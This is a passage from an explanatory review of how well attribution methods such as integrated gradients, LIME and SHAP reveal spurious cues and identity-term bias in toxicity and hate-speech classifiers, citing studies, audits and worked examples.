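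On BERT, integrated gradients with the zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend had the same precision as plain gradient times input in all nine settings, to two decimal places. This may be because BERT normalises each token's vector before its first layer. If all the embeddings shrink by the same factor, normalisation largely undoes the change, so the points between the input and zero add nothing new to the ranking. The mask token was usually a better baseline. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped, but attributing the probability instead of the score lowered the mask baseline's precision on the single token in Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to 0.27.

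LIME was the second-best method for BERT with enough copies. Its precision on the single token in Wikipedia comments was 0.67 with 100 copies and 0.98 with 1,000. It generally did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. The researchers suggest this is because only the unknown-word token occurred while BERT was learning the task. This fits the worry about out-of-distribution inputs in deletion tests, since LIME also uses the classifier's output for texts with missing words.

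### How far the results carry over

In the film review mentioned earlier, the L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score, while gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest. The classifier was a BERT model, so the planted-cue results favour the L2 norm. But the L2 norm has no sign, whereas a very low score from the other two methods can mean that a word counts strongly against the prediction. All three scores could therefore reflect the classifier's reliance on the name, and differ only because two of them show the direction. The planted-cue test does not penalise a method for hiding the sign, because a planted cue always supports the predicted label, but a moderator would want to know whether a word raised or lowered the toxicity score.

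Planted cues are also stronger than most real ones. The token #0 determines the label whenever it serves as a cue, but only 28% of the comments in Civil Comments that mention homosexuality are toxic. A classifier trained on such data might raise its score slightly at "gay" and rely mostly on other words. A method that finds a decisive token might then rank "gay" far below the insults because its influence is weak. To test this, a researcher could plant a token that agrees with the label in 60% of cases, for example. The correct ranking would be harder to establish, because other words would also help the classifier predict the label.

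The experiments used BERT-base, which has 109 million parameters, and an LSTM with 5.4 million. Each result comes from a single training run, so a small difference between two precision values may be due to chance. Bastings and colleagues warn that models of a different size or design may give different results. The ranking of methods changed a lot between BERT and the LSTM, so there is little reason to assume the L2 norm will be best for a newer architecture.

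The procedure is easier to reuse than the ranking. A platform could plant tokens in a copy of its own training data, train its usual classifier on that copy, and choose the attribution method that finds them. The test should include a two-token cue. For the LSTM on IMDB reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 on the single token but only 0.35 on the token in context, so testing only the single token would have been misleading.

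### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Good results on planted cues do not guarantee that a method will work for every classifier, and for a large family of methods no such guarantee is possible. The proof is short. Take any method with these properties:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the comment and the output for the baseline input (completeness).
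- A token that the classifier ignores gets a score of 0.
- If one classifier's output is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs (linearity).

Integrated gradients have all three properties, and so do Shapley values when a fixed token stands for each missing word.

Let *F* be the score of any toxicity classifier. Let *g* be a function that looks only at the fourth word of the comment. It is 0 if that word is "gay" or the mask token, and −5 if the word is "straight". The sum *F* + *g* is a second classifier. To explain its output for "I am a gay teacher", start with the attributions for *g*. All the other words get 0 because *g* ignores them, and by completeness "gay" gets

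*g*("gay") − *g*(mask) = 0 − 0 = 0

By linearity, *F* and *F* + *g* then have identical attributions for this comment. But if "straight" replaces "gay", the score of *F* + *g* falls by 5 more than the score of *F*. The −5 could have been any number, positive or negative. Someone who knows nothing about the classifier except these attributions can therefore only guess whether the swap would raise or lower the score.

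A score of 0 does not show that the classifier ignores a word either. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if exactly one of two words occurs, and 0 otherwise:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*

The output is 0 for a comment with both words, the same as for an empty comment. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give each word a score of 0, because its positive and negative effects cancel out. Yet deleting either word would raise the output to 1.

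The proof assumes that *F* + *g* could be the classifier in question. A neural network can represent such a function, but ordinary training may rarely produce one that treats "gay" and the mask token alike but responds strongly to "straight". So the proof rules out a guarantee but does not show how often a method fails in practice.

The proof therefore does not conflict with the success on planted cues. Those results are averages over particular trained classifiers, in which the cue pushes the prediction firmly in one direction. They also show which of the words present decided the label, whereas the swap concerns a word that is not in the text. The proof does not cover the most successful method for BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient, which is neither complete nor linear. But that method is no better at predicting the swap. If *g* is also flat around the embedding of "gay", adding *g* leaves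 the gradients for this comment unchanged.

Running the classifier on "I am a straight teacher" would show what the swap does, but someone has to think of the swap first.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations for this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. All their data were images: hand X-rays classified by bone age, knee X-rays, and dog photographs classified by breed. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They treated a classifier as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the cue's class. They treated a classifier as normal only if this share stayed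 below 10% for every cue.

They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table gives the similarity for images that contained the tag.

| Task | Method | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier does not use the tag |
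|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they often highlighted it almost as strongly when the classifier did not. For the dog photographs, the normal classifier's gradient map was even closer to the ideal map than the shortcut classifier's. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in both maps would have wrongly concluded that the normal classifier relied on it too.

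The test for unsuspected cues used images without the tag, since a developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at such images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two classifiers' maps for the same image, reasoning that if the maps look alike, nothing will alert the developer. They conclude that the methods did not reveal the cue, but the numbers are less clear. For gradients and integrated gradients, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly what they call weak, so the maps did differ. That difference may not help much, because two separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and a developer has no normal version of the classifier to compare it with.

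The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. Adebayo and colleagues say their findings agree with *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which controlled how much models depended on certain features and found attribution methods ineffective for cues that are not visible. According to Bastings and colleagues, that study also used mainly images, but it included one experiment on whether attention weights point to words known to correlate with the label.

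Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The attribution method was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The table gives some median ratings.

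| What participants saw | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Classifier with shortcut, no warning | Classifier with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad gave the classifier with the shortcut a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions. The lower rating is a sign of doubt but falls short of rejection. With or without the warning, SmoothGrad users gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the classifier with the shortcut a 3. Only participants with TCAV rejected the classifier with the shortcut, and only after the warning. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, so the user has to suspect the concept already.

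It is uncertain how much of this applies to text. A word is always visible, so a cue such as "gay" is more like the tag than the blur. But a classifier might also use a comment's length, its spelling or how often "you" appears in it, and no single word contains these cues. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

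### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain information about unsuspected cues, even if people cannot see it. They also objected that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures are hard to interpret. When they replaced the attribution maps with pure noise, the similarity to the ideal map was still 0.965.

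In their own test, a second classifier replaces the human observer. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in computer-generated images of simple shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The second classifier learned to tell from a single explanation which group a model came from. They trained it on explanations from 140 of the models and tested it on explanations from the other 60. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations contained no usable information.

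With integrated gradients, its accuracy was 72–83% on dSprites and 99–100% on 3dshapes. It did well on 3dshapes even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a different class from the one with the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

This answers Adebayo and colleagues only in part. The second classifier learned from 140 models for which someone already knew the answer, all with the same planted cue, so the cue was not really unknown. A developer with one classifier and no suspected cue could not train a second classifier this way. The result also wouldn't identify the cue; at best, it would show that the developer's classifier resembles models with a certain shortcut. The second classifier may also have picked up some other trace of training on altered images. Still, the experiment shows that a highlight may contain evidence of a cue that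 people fail to spot there.

### Proposing cues and editing them out

If people cannot spot an unsuspected cue in a highlight, another approach is to list many candidate cues and test each one. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this for text classifiers in *UNMASK* and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa.

A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One line might check whether a sentence contains "no", "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each line against the description of its pattern. For Civil Comments, GPT-4o made 1,695 suggestions, and 223 remained after the program removed duplicates and faulty code.

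The program then tests whether each pattern correlates with a label. It uses the odds ratio, which for a label that occurs with probability *p* is

odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*) with the pattern] / [*p*/(1 − *p*) without it]

In Civil Comments, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with about 8% of the rest. That gives an odds ratio of (0.28/0.72)/(0.08/0.92), or about 4.5. A pattern qualifies if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and its correlation is statistically significant, and if both conditions hold again on held-out texts. The program keeps the ten best patterns.

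A pattern can correlate with a label in the data without the classifier using it. The program therefore tests the classifier on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, such as harmless comments that mention a religion. If the classifier predicts the associated label, here "toxic", more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern, the program moves on to editing.

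GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still fits. The program then compares the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern before and after the edit. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that the label was still correct in 94 and the pattern was gone in 98.

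### What the edits changed

MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in it. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the largest effect was that the two sentences share more than two words, which is associated with "follows". Editing this pattern out lowered the probability of that label by an average of 15 points. RoBERTa did not measurably rely on three patterns that BERT used to predict contradiction, even though both models learned from the same data.

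The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was a word such as "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Neither classifier passed the test for it, and the researchers conclude that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance. This result is weak evidence for that, because only 27 edited pairs were available and the average fall of 7.4 points was about the same as the 7.9 points for ordinary negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. The three patterns that BERT used and RoBERTa did not are better evidence.

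For sentiment, the patterns were lists of words such as "excellent" and "worst". The program could test five patterns on SST2 and eight on IMDB, and BERT did not rely on any of them. The average change was 0.26 points on SST2 and 0.67 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the right answer because sentiment words are what the task is about. But the edit had to preserve the sentiment, so if "an excellent film" becomes "a film I would gladly watch again", the classifier can still recognise praise. The result shows that the classifier doesn't need "excellent", but the word may still have contributed to the original prediction, so a highlight on it could be faithful.

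All ten patterns from Civil Comments passed on both classifiers. The table gives some of the falls in BERT's probability of "toxic".

| Pattern | Fall in points |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

These figures are upper limits, because the program edits out all the patterns in a comment at once. With the toy classifier, removing both "gay" and "idiot" from the comment about the neighbour lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.12, and the program attributes the 87-point fall to both patterns. Removing "gay" alone would lower it by only 11 points. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore ran a stricter test in which each edit removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed on BERT, all except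 the interjections.

Insults had the largest effect, but the explanation for sentiment implies that these edits should have made little difference, because "idiot" is as central to toxicity as "excellent" is to praise. Perhaps the sentiment classifier recognises praise in other words, while the toxicity classifier depends heavily on a list of insults and misses abuse without them. Even when the program shows that a classifier relies on a pattern, a person has to decide whether the pattern is a bad reason.

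The search did find cues that simpler statistics missed. The ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults, whereas six of the ten patterns from *UNMASK* contained identity terms, together covering six of the eight groups that the dataset labels. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's last layer. This raised BERT's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst from 59% to 72%.

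### A tested pattern and a highlighted word

The average fall of 49 points for terms for sexual orientation in *UNMASK* describes the classifier's behaviour across many comments. It does not show that "gay" determined the classification of one particular comment, which is what the teacher needs for an appeal. A highlight is about that comment, but it does not show whether the classifier treats other comments in the same way.

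Highlights and edits also depend on different assumptions. A highlight on "gay" is evidence that the classifier relies on the word only if the attribution method is faithful for that classifier, and the tests with planted cues show how much that varies. The edits need no attribution method because they compare the classifier's output for two complete texts, which also largely avoids the problem of sentences with words removed. But they depend on a language model to change only the pattern, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed.

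Some cues suit only one of the two approaches. Code can count how often "you" appears in a comment or measure the comment's length, neither of which a highlight can show as a single cue. But the program only tests patterns that the language model generates and can write as code, so it misses cues such as topic or style. An attribution scores every token, including ones nobody would have thought to test. An unexpected word that repeatedly ranks near the top may be the first sign that the classifier is using a shortcut.

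A developer could therefore use the edits to find suspected cues and attributions to see where those cues matter. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions for inputs that contain the suspected cue, and for the class it points to. If the cue is sexual orientation, the developer would explain the "toxic" score of comments that mention it. Since the attribution maps also highlighted tags that a classifier did not use, the developer should still replace or remove the word in some of those comments and run the classifier again.

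## How do biased moderation datasets distort classifiers and their explanations?

The classifiers in the *UNMASK* experiments that relied on terms for sexual orientation had learned to do so from Civil Comments, where comments with such terms are toxic more often than other comments. Researchers can unintentionally create or strengthen such correlations through the posts they collect and the labels annotators assign.

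### How a harmless word comes to predict abuse

Most comments are not abusive, so researchers often find abuse by searching for slurs. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 abusive posts by searching for anti-Muslim slurs, and 300 of them also contain the word "Muslim". The researcher then adds 1,000 harmless posts picked at random, and only 10 of those contain the word. In this collection 300 of the 310 posts with "Muslim" are abusive, which is 97%, even if most posts about Muslims on the platform are harmless. A logistic classifier that looked only at this word would fit the data best with a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds ratio:

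*w* = ln[(300/10) / (700/990)] ≈ 3.7

That is more than the toy classifier's weight of 3 for "gay".

In real datasets, neutral identity terms can appear mostly in text labelled toxic. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) looked for such terms in HateXplain, a dataset initially collected through keyword searches. Annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing these terms toxic, though the share varied by identity group.

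| Group named | Sentences | Share labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 4,140 | 97% |
| Jewish | 953 | 89% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 552 | 76% |
| Black | 1,053 | 71% |
| Women | 2,294 | 71% |
| Asian | 122 | 63% |

A high weight on "Muslim" helps a classifier fit these posts more than a high weight on "Asian" does. Dixon and colleagues studied this kind of problem in 2018 and called it unintended bias. They built 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic, from templates in which the identity term can change while the other words stay the same.

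Topics and authors can have the same effect as search terms. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Wiegand and colleagues, report that a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. A classifier can then do well by recognising that author's favourite subjects and phrases. Testing it on held-out tweets from the same dataset would not expose the problem, because the same author wrote most of the racist tweets there too.

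Dialect bias can come from the labels. Sap and colleagues found that features typical of African-American English correlate more strongly with hate labels than features typical of what they call White-aligned English. One possible cause is that annotators misread friendly posts in a dialect they don't speak. A classifier that copies their mistakes counts as accurate because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Highlights are also of limited help for detecting this bias, since a dialect consists of many spellings and grammatical forms, and each may get only a small score.

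### An audit of five commercial services

A platform that buys moderation as a service usually cannot inspect the training data. Hartmann and colleagues tested five such services with over five million queries between March and August 2024. They used Civil Comments, HateXplain and two collections of more indirect hate speech. One, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-generated sentences that avoid slurs. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that a service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful or toxic texts that it missed.

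| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5%, 8.1% | 44.2%, 20.0% | 7.2%, 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4%, 1.8% | 76.8%, 4.0% | 39.1%, 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4%, 28.1% | 61.2%, 10.3% | 16.4%, 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1%, 25.6% | 41.1%, 8.9% | 5.6%, 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 3.3%, 20.9% | 42.3%, 20.6% | 1.2%, 75.4% |

All five services wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts, many of which share vocabulary with the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, which lacks that vocabulary, Perspective API missed three quarters of the hateful text. OpenAI's ToxiGen figures need some caution, because on balanced data they imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%.

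For individual groups, the audit mainly reports pinned AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. "Pinned" means that half of the texts concern the group and half come from the whole dataset. If a service added 0.2 to the score of every comment about gay people, some harmless ones would outrank toxic comments on other subjects, and pinned AUC would fall. On Civil Comments, Perspective API reached 98% for Latinx people and 93% for Jewish people, but 87% for Black people and 86% for LGBTQIA+ people. Amazon's results on that dataset were also lowest for Black and LGBTQIA+ people.

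Google's service had the highest error rate for any group, flagging up to 99% of harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish or disabled people. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. Topic scores may explain this. The service also scores texts for topics such as "Religion & belief" and "Health", and both appear in the paper's list of hate speech sub-categories. The researchers used the highest score among the categories they considered relevant. If those included these two, a neutral sentence about Judaism or disability could count as flagged merely because of its subject.

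Error rates can also differ because one group's texts are harder to judge. The second experiment avoids this by swapping only the identity term, as in "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". The researchers tested 34 pairs of terms in Dixon's templates and in HateXplain sentences. "Gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 compared with its counterpart. Terms for Latinx people mostly scored slightly lower than the corresponding terms for white people. The gaps were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, as would be expected if insults had already pushed the score close to its maximum.

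A service could rely heavily on identity terms and still score two groups similarly, so a small gap when one term is swapped for another does not show that the service ignores them. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42, "Being Christian is fun" 0.36 and "Being male is fun" 0.18. Swapping the two religions changes the score by only 0.06, but both sentences score about twice as high as the one about men.

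In the third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. For harmless ToxiGen texts that OpenAI's service had flagged, the five words with the highest average SHAP scores were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Of Google's top 50 word groups, 26 were identity terms. Where services had missed hate, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" often lowered the services' scores.

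Two of the researchers also sorted 928 wrongly flagged texts by the likely reason for the mistake. They attributed 27% of Microsoft's mistakes, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective API's to a neutral mention of a group. But they relied on SHAP highlights to sort the texts, choosing this category when a sentence was neutral and only the group's name was highlighted. The percentages therefore assume that SHAP is faithful for these services, which nobody had tested. The evidence for "gay" is stronger because the swaps, which need no attribution method, support the same conclusion.

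### Used and shown, used and missed, unused and marked

An audit that relies on highlights can go wrong when a highlight misses an identity term that the classifier uses, or marks one that it does not use. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) give examples of both in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, although they did not set out to classify them this way.

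Researchers trained one BERT classifier on 4,000 English tweets and another on 5,000 Italian tweets, with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.80 respectively. The tweets were collected through keyword searches, and the English classifier learned to associate certain words with harmful content. It wrongly flagged 49% of all harmless test tweets, but 93% of the harmless tweets containing "p*ssy".

The study compares gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion (SOC). Like occlusion, SOC masks a word, but it repeats this with different surrounding words from a language model and averages the results. In the table, a positive attribution counts towards "misogynous", but plain gradients have no sign. The researchers scaled the scores for each text so that their absolute values add up to 1. The second column gives the change in the probability of "misogynous" when the word is deleted.

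| Word and text | Deletion | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" in "You are a smart woman" | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| "Ann" in "Ann is in the kitchen" | −0.404 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| "boy" in "You p*ssy boy" | +0.008 | 0.18 | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| "David" in "David is in the kitchen" | −0.010 | 0.19 | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.25 |

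The classifier wrongly labeled "You are a smart woman" misogynous, and deleting "woman" cut its confidence by almost half or more. SHAP and SOC both show that the classifier used this identity term. Integrated gradients instead give "woman" a negative score, as if the word had counted against the misogynous label, and give the highest score to "are". A developer who saw only the integrated gradients scores would not suspect a problem with how the classifier treats women.

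The word "boy" shows the opposite error. Deleting it changes the probability by less than one point, but integrated gradients give it by far the largest score in the text. Attanasio and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because the score is negative and deleting the word slightly raises the probability, so the direction is right. But the size is badly wrong, and a reader of the highlight would think "boy" had a strong influence.

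The name "David" is a similar case, although it is not an identity term. The classifier gives "David is in the kitchen" a probability of 0.14 and "Ann is in the kitchen" 0.53. Without the name, the probability is 0.13 in both cases. Although only "Ann" has much effect, SHAP and SOC give the two names scores of about the same size with opposite signs. This is partly because the scores in each text are scaled to add up to 1, even when no word has much effect.

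Neither example proves that the classifier ignores the word, because deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter in combination. The hospital tags in Adebayo and colleagues' X-rays are firmer evidence of this kind of error, because the researchers had separately tested whether the classifiers used the tag.

### Which methods passed

Attanasio and colleagues conclude that SHAP and SOC give plausible and faithful explanations, and that gradients, integrated gradients and attention do not. They based this conclusion on a discussion of individual texts. They judged plausibility against their own expectations and tested faithfulness by deleting one token at a time, a test that favours methods that remove words.

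Their main examples are seven texts, five English and two Italian. Readers can use the published scores to check how often the token with a method's largest absolute score is also the one whose deletion changes the probability most.

| Method | Texts out of seven |
|---|---|
| SOC | 6 |
| Gradient | 6 |
| SHAP | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 |

Seven texts are too few for a ranking, but they do not support grouping plain gradients with integrated gradients. Plain gradients found the decisive token as often as SOC did. This agrees with the planted-cue tests, where the L2 norm of the gradient worked best on BERT. However, plain gradients cannot show the direction of a token's effect, which matters in one of the Italian examples.

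That text is a crude remark about a woman that starts with a two-word vulgar interjection, which Italians use much as English speakers use "holy shit". The classifier gave the whole text a 0.03 probability of being misogynous, but 0.97 once the interjection's first word was removed. Here the classifier missed abuse because of the shortcut, instead of producing a false alarm. SHAP (−0.69) and SOC (−0.56) correctly showed that the word lowered the score. Its gradient was 0.17, which a moderator could easily take as a sign that the swearing made the text look misogynous.

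Attention was even less informative. For "You are a smart woman", one attention head in BERT's third layer concentrated on "a", another head in the same layer did not, and a head in the tenth layer linked "smart" and "woman". Nothing in these maps shows which head to rely on. The researchers also tried effective attention, which leaves out the part of the weights that cannot affect a layer's output, and got nearly the same maps.

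### Necessary for the decision, or enough for it

Even a faithful attribution score may not show whether a classifier uses an identity term reasonably. Hate speech, unlike general abuse, attacks people as members of a group, so a good hate speech classifier has to take group names into account, but it should not flag a comment merely for containing one.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) therefore replaces the single score with two. A word's necessity is high if changing the word tends to change the decision. Its sufficiency is high if the word tends to produce the same decision in other text. This sufficiency score differs from the deletion measure of the same name, for which smaller values are better.

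Necessity and sufficiency can both be worked out by hand for a comment with one group name and one insult. The group name's necessity is how much the output falls when a neutral word replaces the group name. Its sufficiency is the output when the group name stays and a neutral word replaces the insult. With a real classifier, one would average over many replacements. The table shows the group name's scores under two rules.

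| The classifier flags comments with | Shapley value | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a group name or an insult | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| a group name and an insult | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first rule flags "I am a gay teacher", and the second is a crude but sensible rule for hate speech. Shapley values again do not distinguish between the two rules.

The paper applies the two scores to six classifiers, three trained on hate labels and three on abuse labels. The test sentences openly attack women or Muslims and come from HateCheck, a collection of short texts grouped by the ability they test. In five of the six classifiers, "Muslims" had high sufficiency and "women" had significantly lower sufficiency. The word "Muslims" could therefore be enough to make them label a neutral text as hate speech. For each group, classifiers with higher sufficiency also made more mistakes on harmless sentences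 that mention the group, so the score predicts an error that people can check separately.

Among the hate speech classifiers, the one with the highest necessity for both words made the fewest mistakes on abuse aimed at objects, individuals or groups that hate speech rules do not protect. A classifier trained on abuse labels had the lowest necessity, which is reasonable because an insult is abusive whether or not it names a group.

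The necessity score still depends on the choice of replacements. If most of the replacements for "Muslims" are names of other groups, the score measures whether the prediction depends on this particular group. With replacements such as "teachers", it measures whether the prediction depends on a protected group being named at all. A classifier that treats all religions alike could therefore score low when the replacements are other religious groups and high when they are words like "teachers".

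### Explanations that work better for one gender

Bias could affect the highlights as well as the classifier, making them less faithful for one group than for another. Some people would then have worse evidence for appealing a moderation decision, and average faithfulness over all posts would not show the difference.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested this on three tasks, none of them moderation. The first is to classify the gender of a sentence or of its subject, using pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". The second is to detect stereotypes in similar pairs written by the language model Claude. The third is to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants. The researchers trained five models five times each and applied six attribution methods. They used four measures of faithfulness, two of complexity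 (how many words share the attribution) and one of robustness (how much an explanation changes after a tiny change to the input).

For each combination, they tested whether scores differed between male and female texts, and expressed the size of the gap as

*d* = (male average − female average) / √((*σ*²_male + *σ*²_female)/2)

where *σ*² is the variance within each group. The gap was statistically significant in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations, and in 54.8% it was also at least 0.2 in size, a common threshold for a small effect. SHAP exceeded both thresholds in 59% of its combinations, LIME in 57% and integrated gradients in 49%. Robustness gaps of at least 0.2 occurred in 85% of runs on the gender task, 45% on reoffending and 42% on stereotypes.

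Some gaps were much larger than 0.2. The table gives average values of *d* for comprehensiveness on the whole-sentence gender task. The averages include only runs with a significant gap, which was every run except for integrated gradients. Negative values mean that explanations of female sentences scored higher.

| Method | BERT | FairBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1.68 | −2.41 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.31 | −0.32 |
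| LIME | −1.46 | −1.65 |
| SHAP | −1.42 | −1.52 |

FairBERTa was trained on texts with altered gender words, which should reduce bias, but its gaps on this task were no smaller. Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the gender pairs alone, and more than 80% of those runs still showed a significant gap. They conclude that biased data cannot be the only cause and that the attribution methods contribute.

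Comprehensiveness scores can also differ when both highlights are perfect. Suppose a classifier predicts the subject's gender in "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". It gives the correct gender a probability of 1 in both, and the perfect highlights are "She" and "He". Deleting the highlighted word leaves "takes her to a hospital" each time. If the classifier gives this fragment a probability *q* of "female", comprehensiveness is 1 − *q* for the first sentence and *q* for the second. With *q* = 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3. They are equal only if *q* is 0.5, and nothing in training makes it 0.5, because the training data has no sentences without a gendered subject.

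This would explain two of the study's other results. The direction of the gap was often the same for all methods applied to one model, as we would expect if the direction depended on *q*. For GPT-2 with plain gradients, *d* varied so much between training runs that it must have been positive in some and negative in others. The argument does not cover complexity or robustness, where the gaps may well come from the methods.

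It also affects the comparison between methods, because a method that highlights irrelevant words gets a comprehensiveness near 0 for both genders and so shows no gap. Integrated gradients may look fairer than SHAP in the table because it highlights the gendered words less often. A better comparison would rescale each score by the best and worst scores possible for that sentence, as *Normalized AOPC* does to compare classifiers. In the hospital example, both perfect highlights would then score 1.

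## Can attributions expose bias against groups, or help remove it?

An auditor who suspects a classifier of bias could explain all of its predictions and first check those where an identity term has a high score. A developer could train the classifier so that these terms get low scores. Wang and colleagues tested both ideas on toxic-comment classifiers, and also tested whether explanations can show which of several classifiers is fairest.

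### How unfair is one prediction?

The study uses comments that name a group by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). It leaves out comments that refer to groups with slurs, because a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on these comments and prompted three small language models (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to say whether a comment was toxic. They ran the experiments on Civil Comments and again on the Jigsaw competition data. The competition's comments also come from Civil Comments, so the second run is weaker confirmation than a run on unrelated data would be.

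To measure individual unfairness, they swap the group. Let *f*_ŷ(*x*) be the probability of the predicted class for comment *x*, and let *x*[*g*′] be the same comment with the identity terms of another group *g*′. Then

IU(*x*) = |*f*_ŷ(*x*) − mean of *f*_ŷ(*x*[*g*′]) over all other groups *g*′|

The unfairness of the toy classifier's prediction, measured by replacing "gay" with "straight", is 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 for "I am a gay teacher" but only 0.11 for "My gay neighbour is an idiot".

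With three religions, differences can cancel out. If a comment about Muslims scores 0.5 and its Christian and Jewish versions score 0.3 and 0.7, the measured unfairness is 0, even though the prediction depends on the religion.

After ordinary training, BERT's average unfairness on Civil Comments was 3.2 percentage points for race, 0.7 for gender and 1.3 for religion. Most swaps therefore changed little, and the explanations had to pick out the exceptions. For each comment, the researchers recorded the classifier's reliance on identity terms:

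reliance(*x*, *c*) = *a*ⱼ, where *j* is the identity term with the largest |*a*ⱼ|

and *a*ⱼ is its attribution for class *c*. They calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness separately for each combination of group and predicted class, dropped the signs and averaged the results.

### Which scores find the unfair predictions?

They compared 16 variants of attribution methods. The table gives some of the correlations for race on Civil Comments.

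| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
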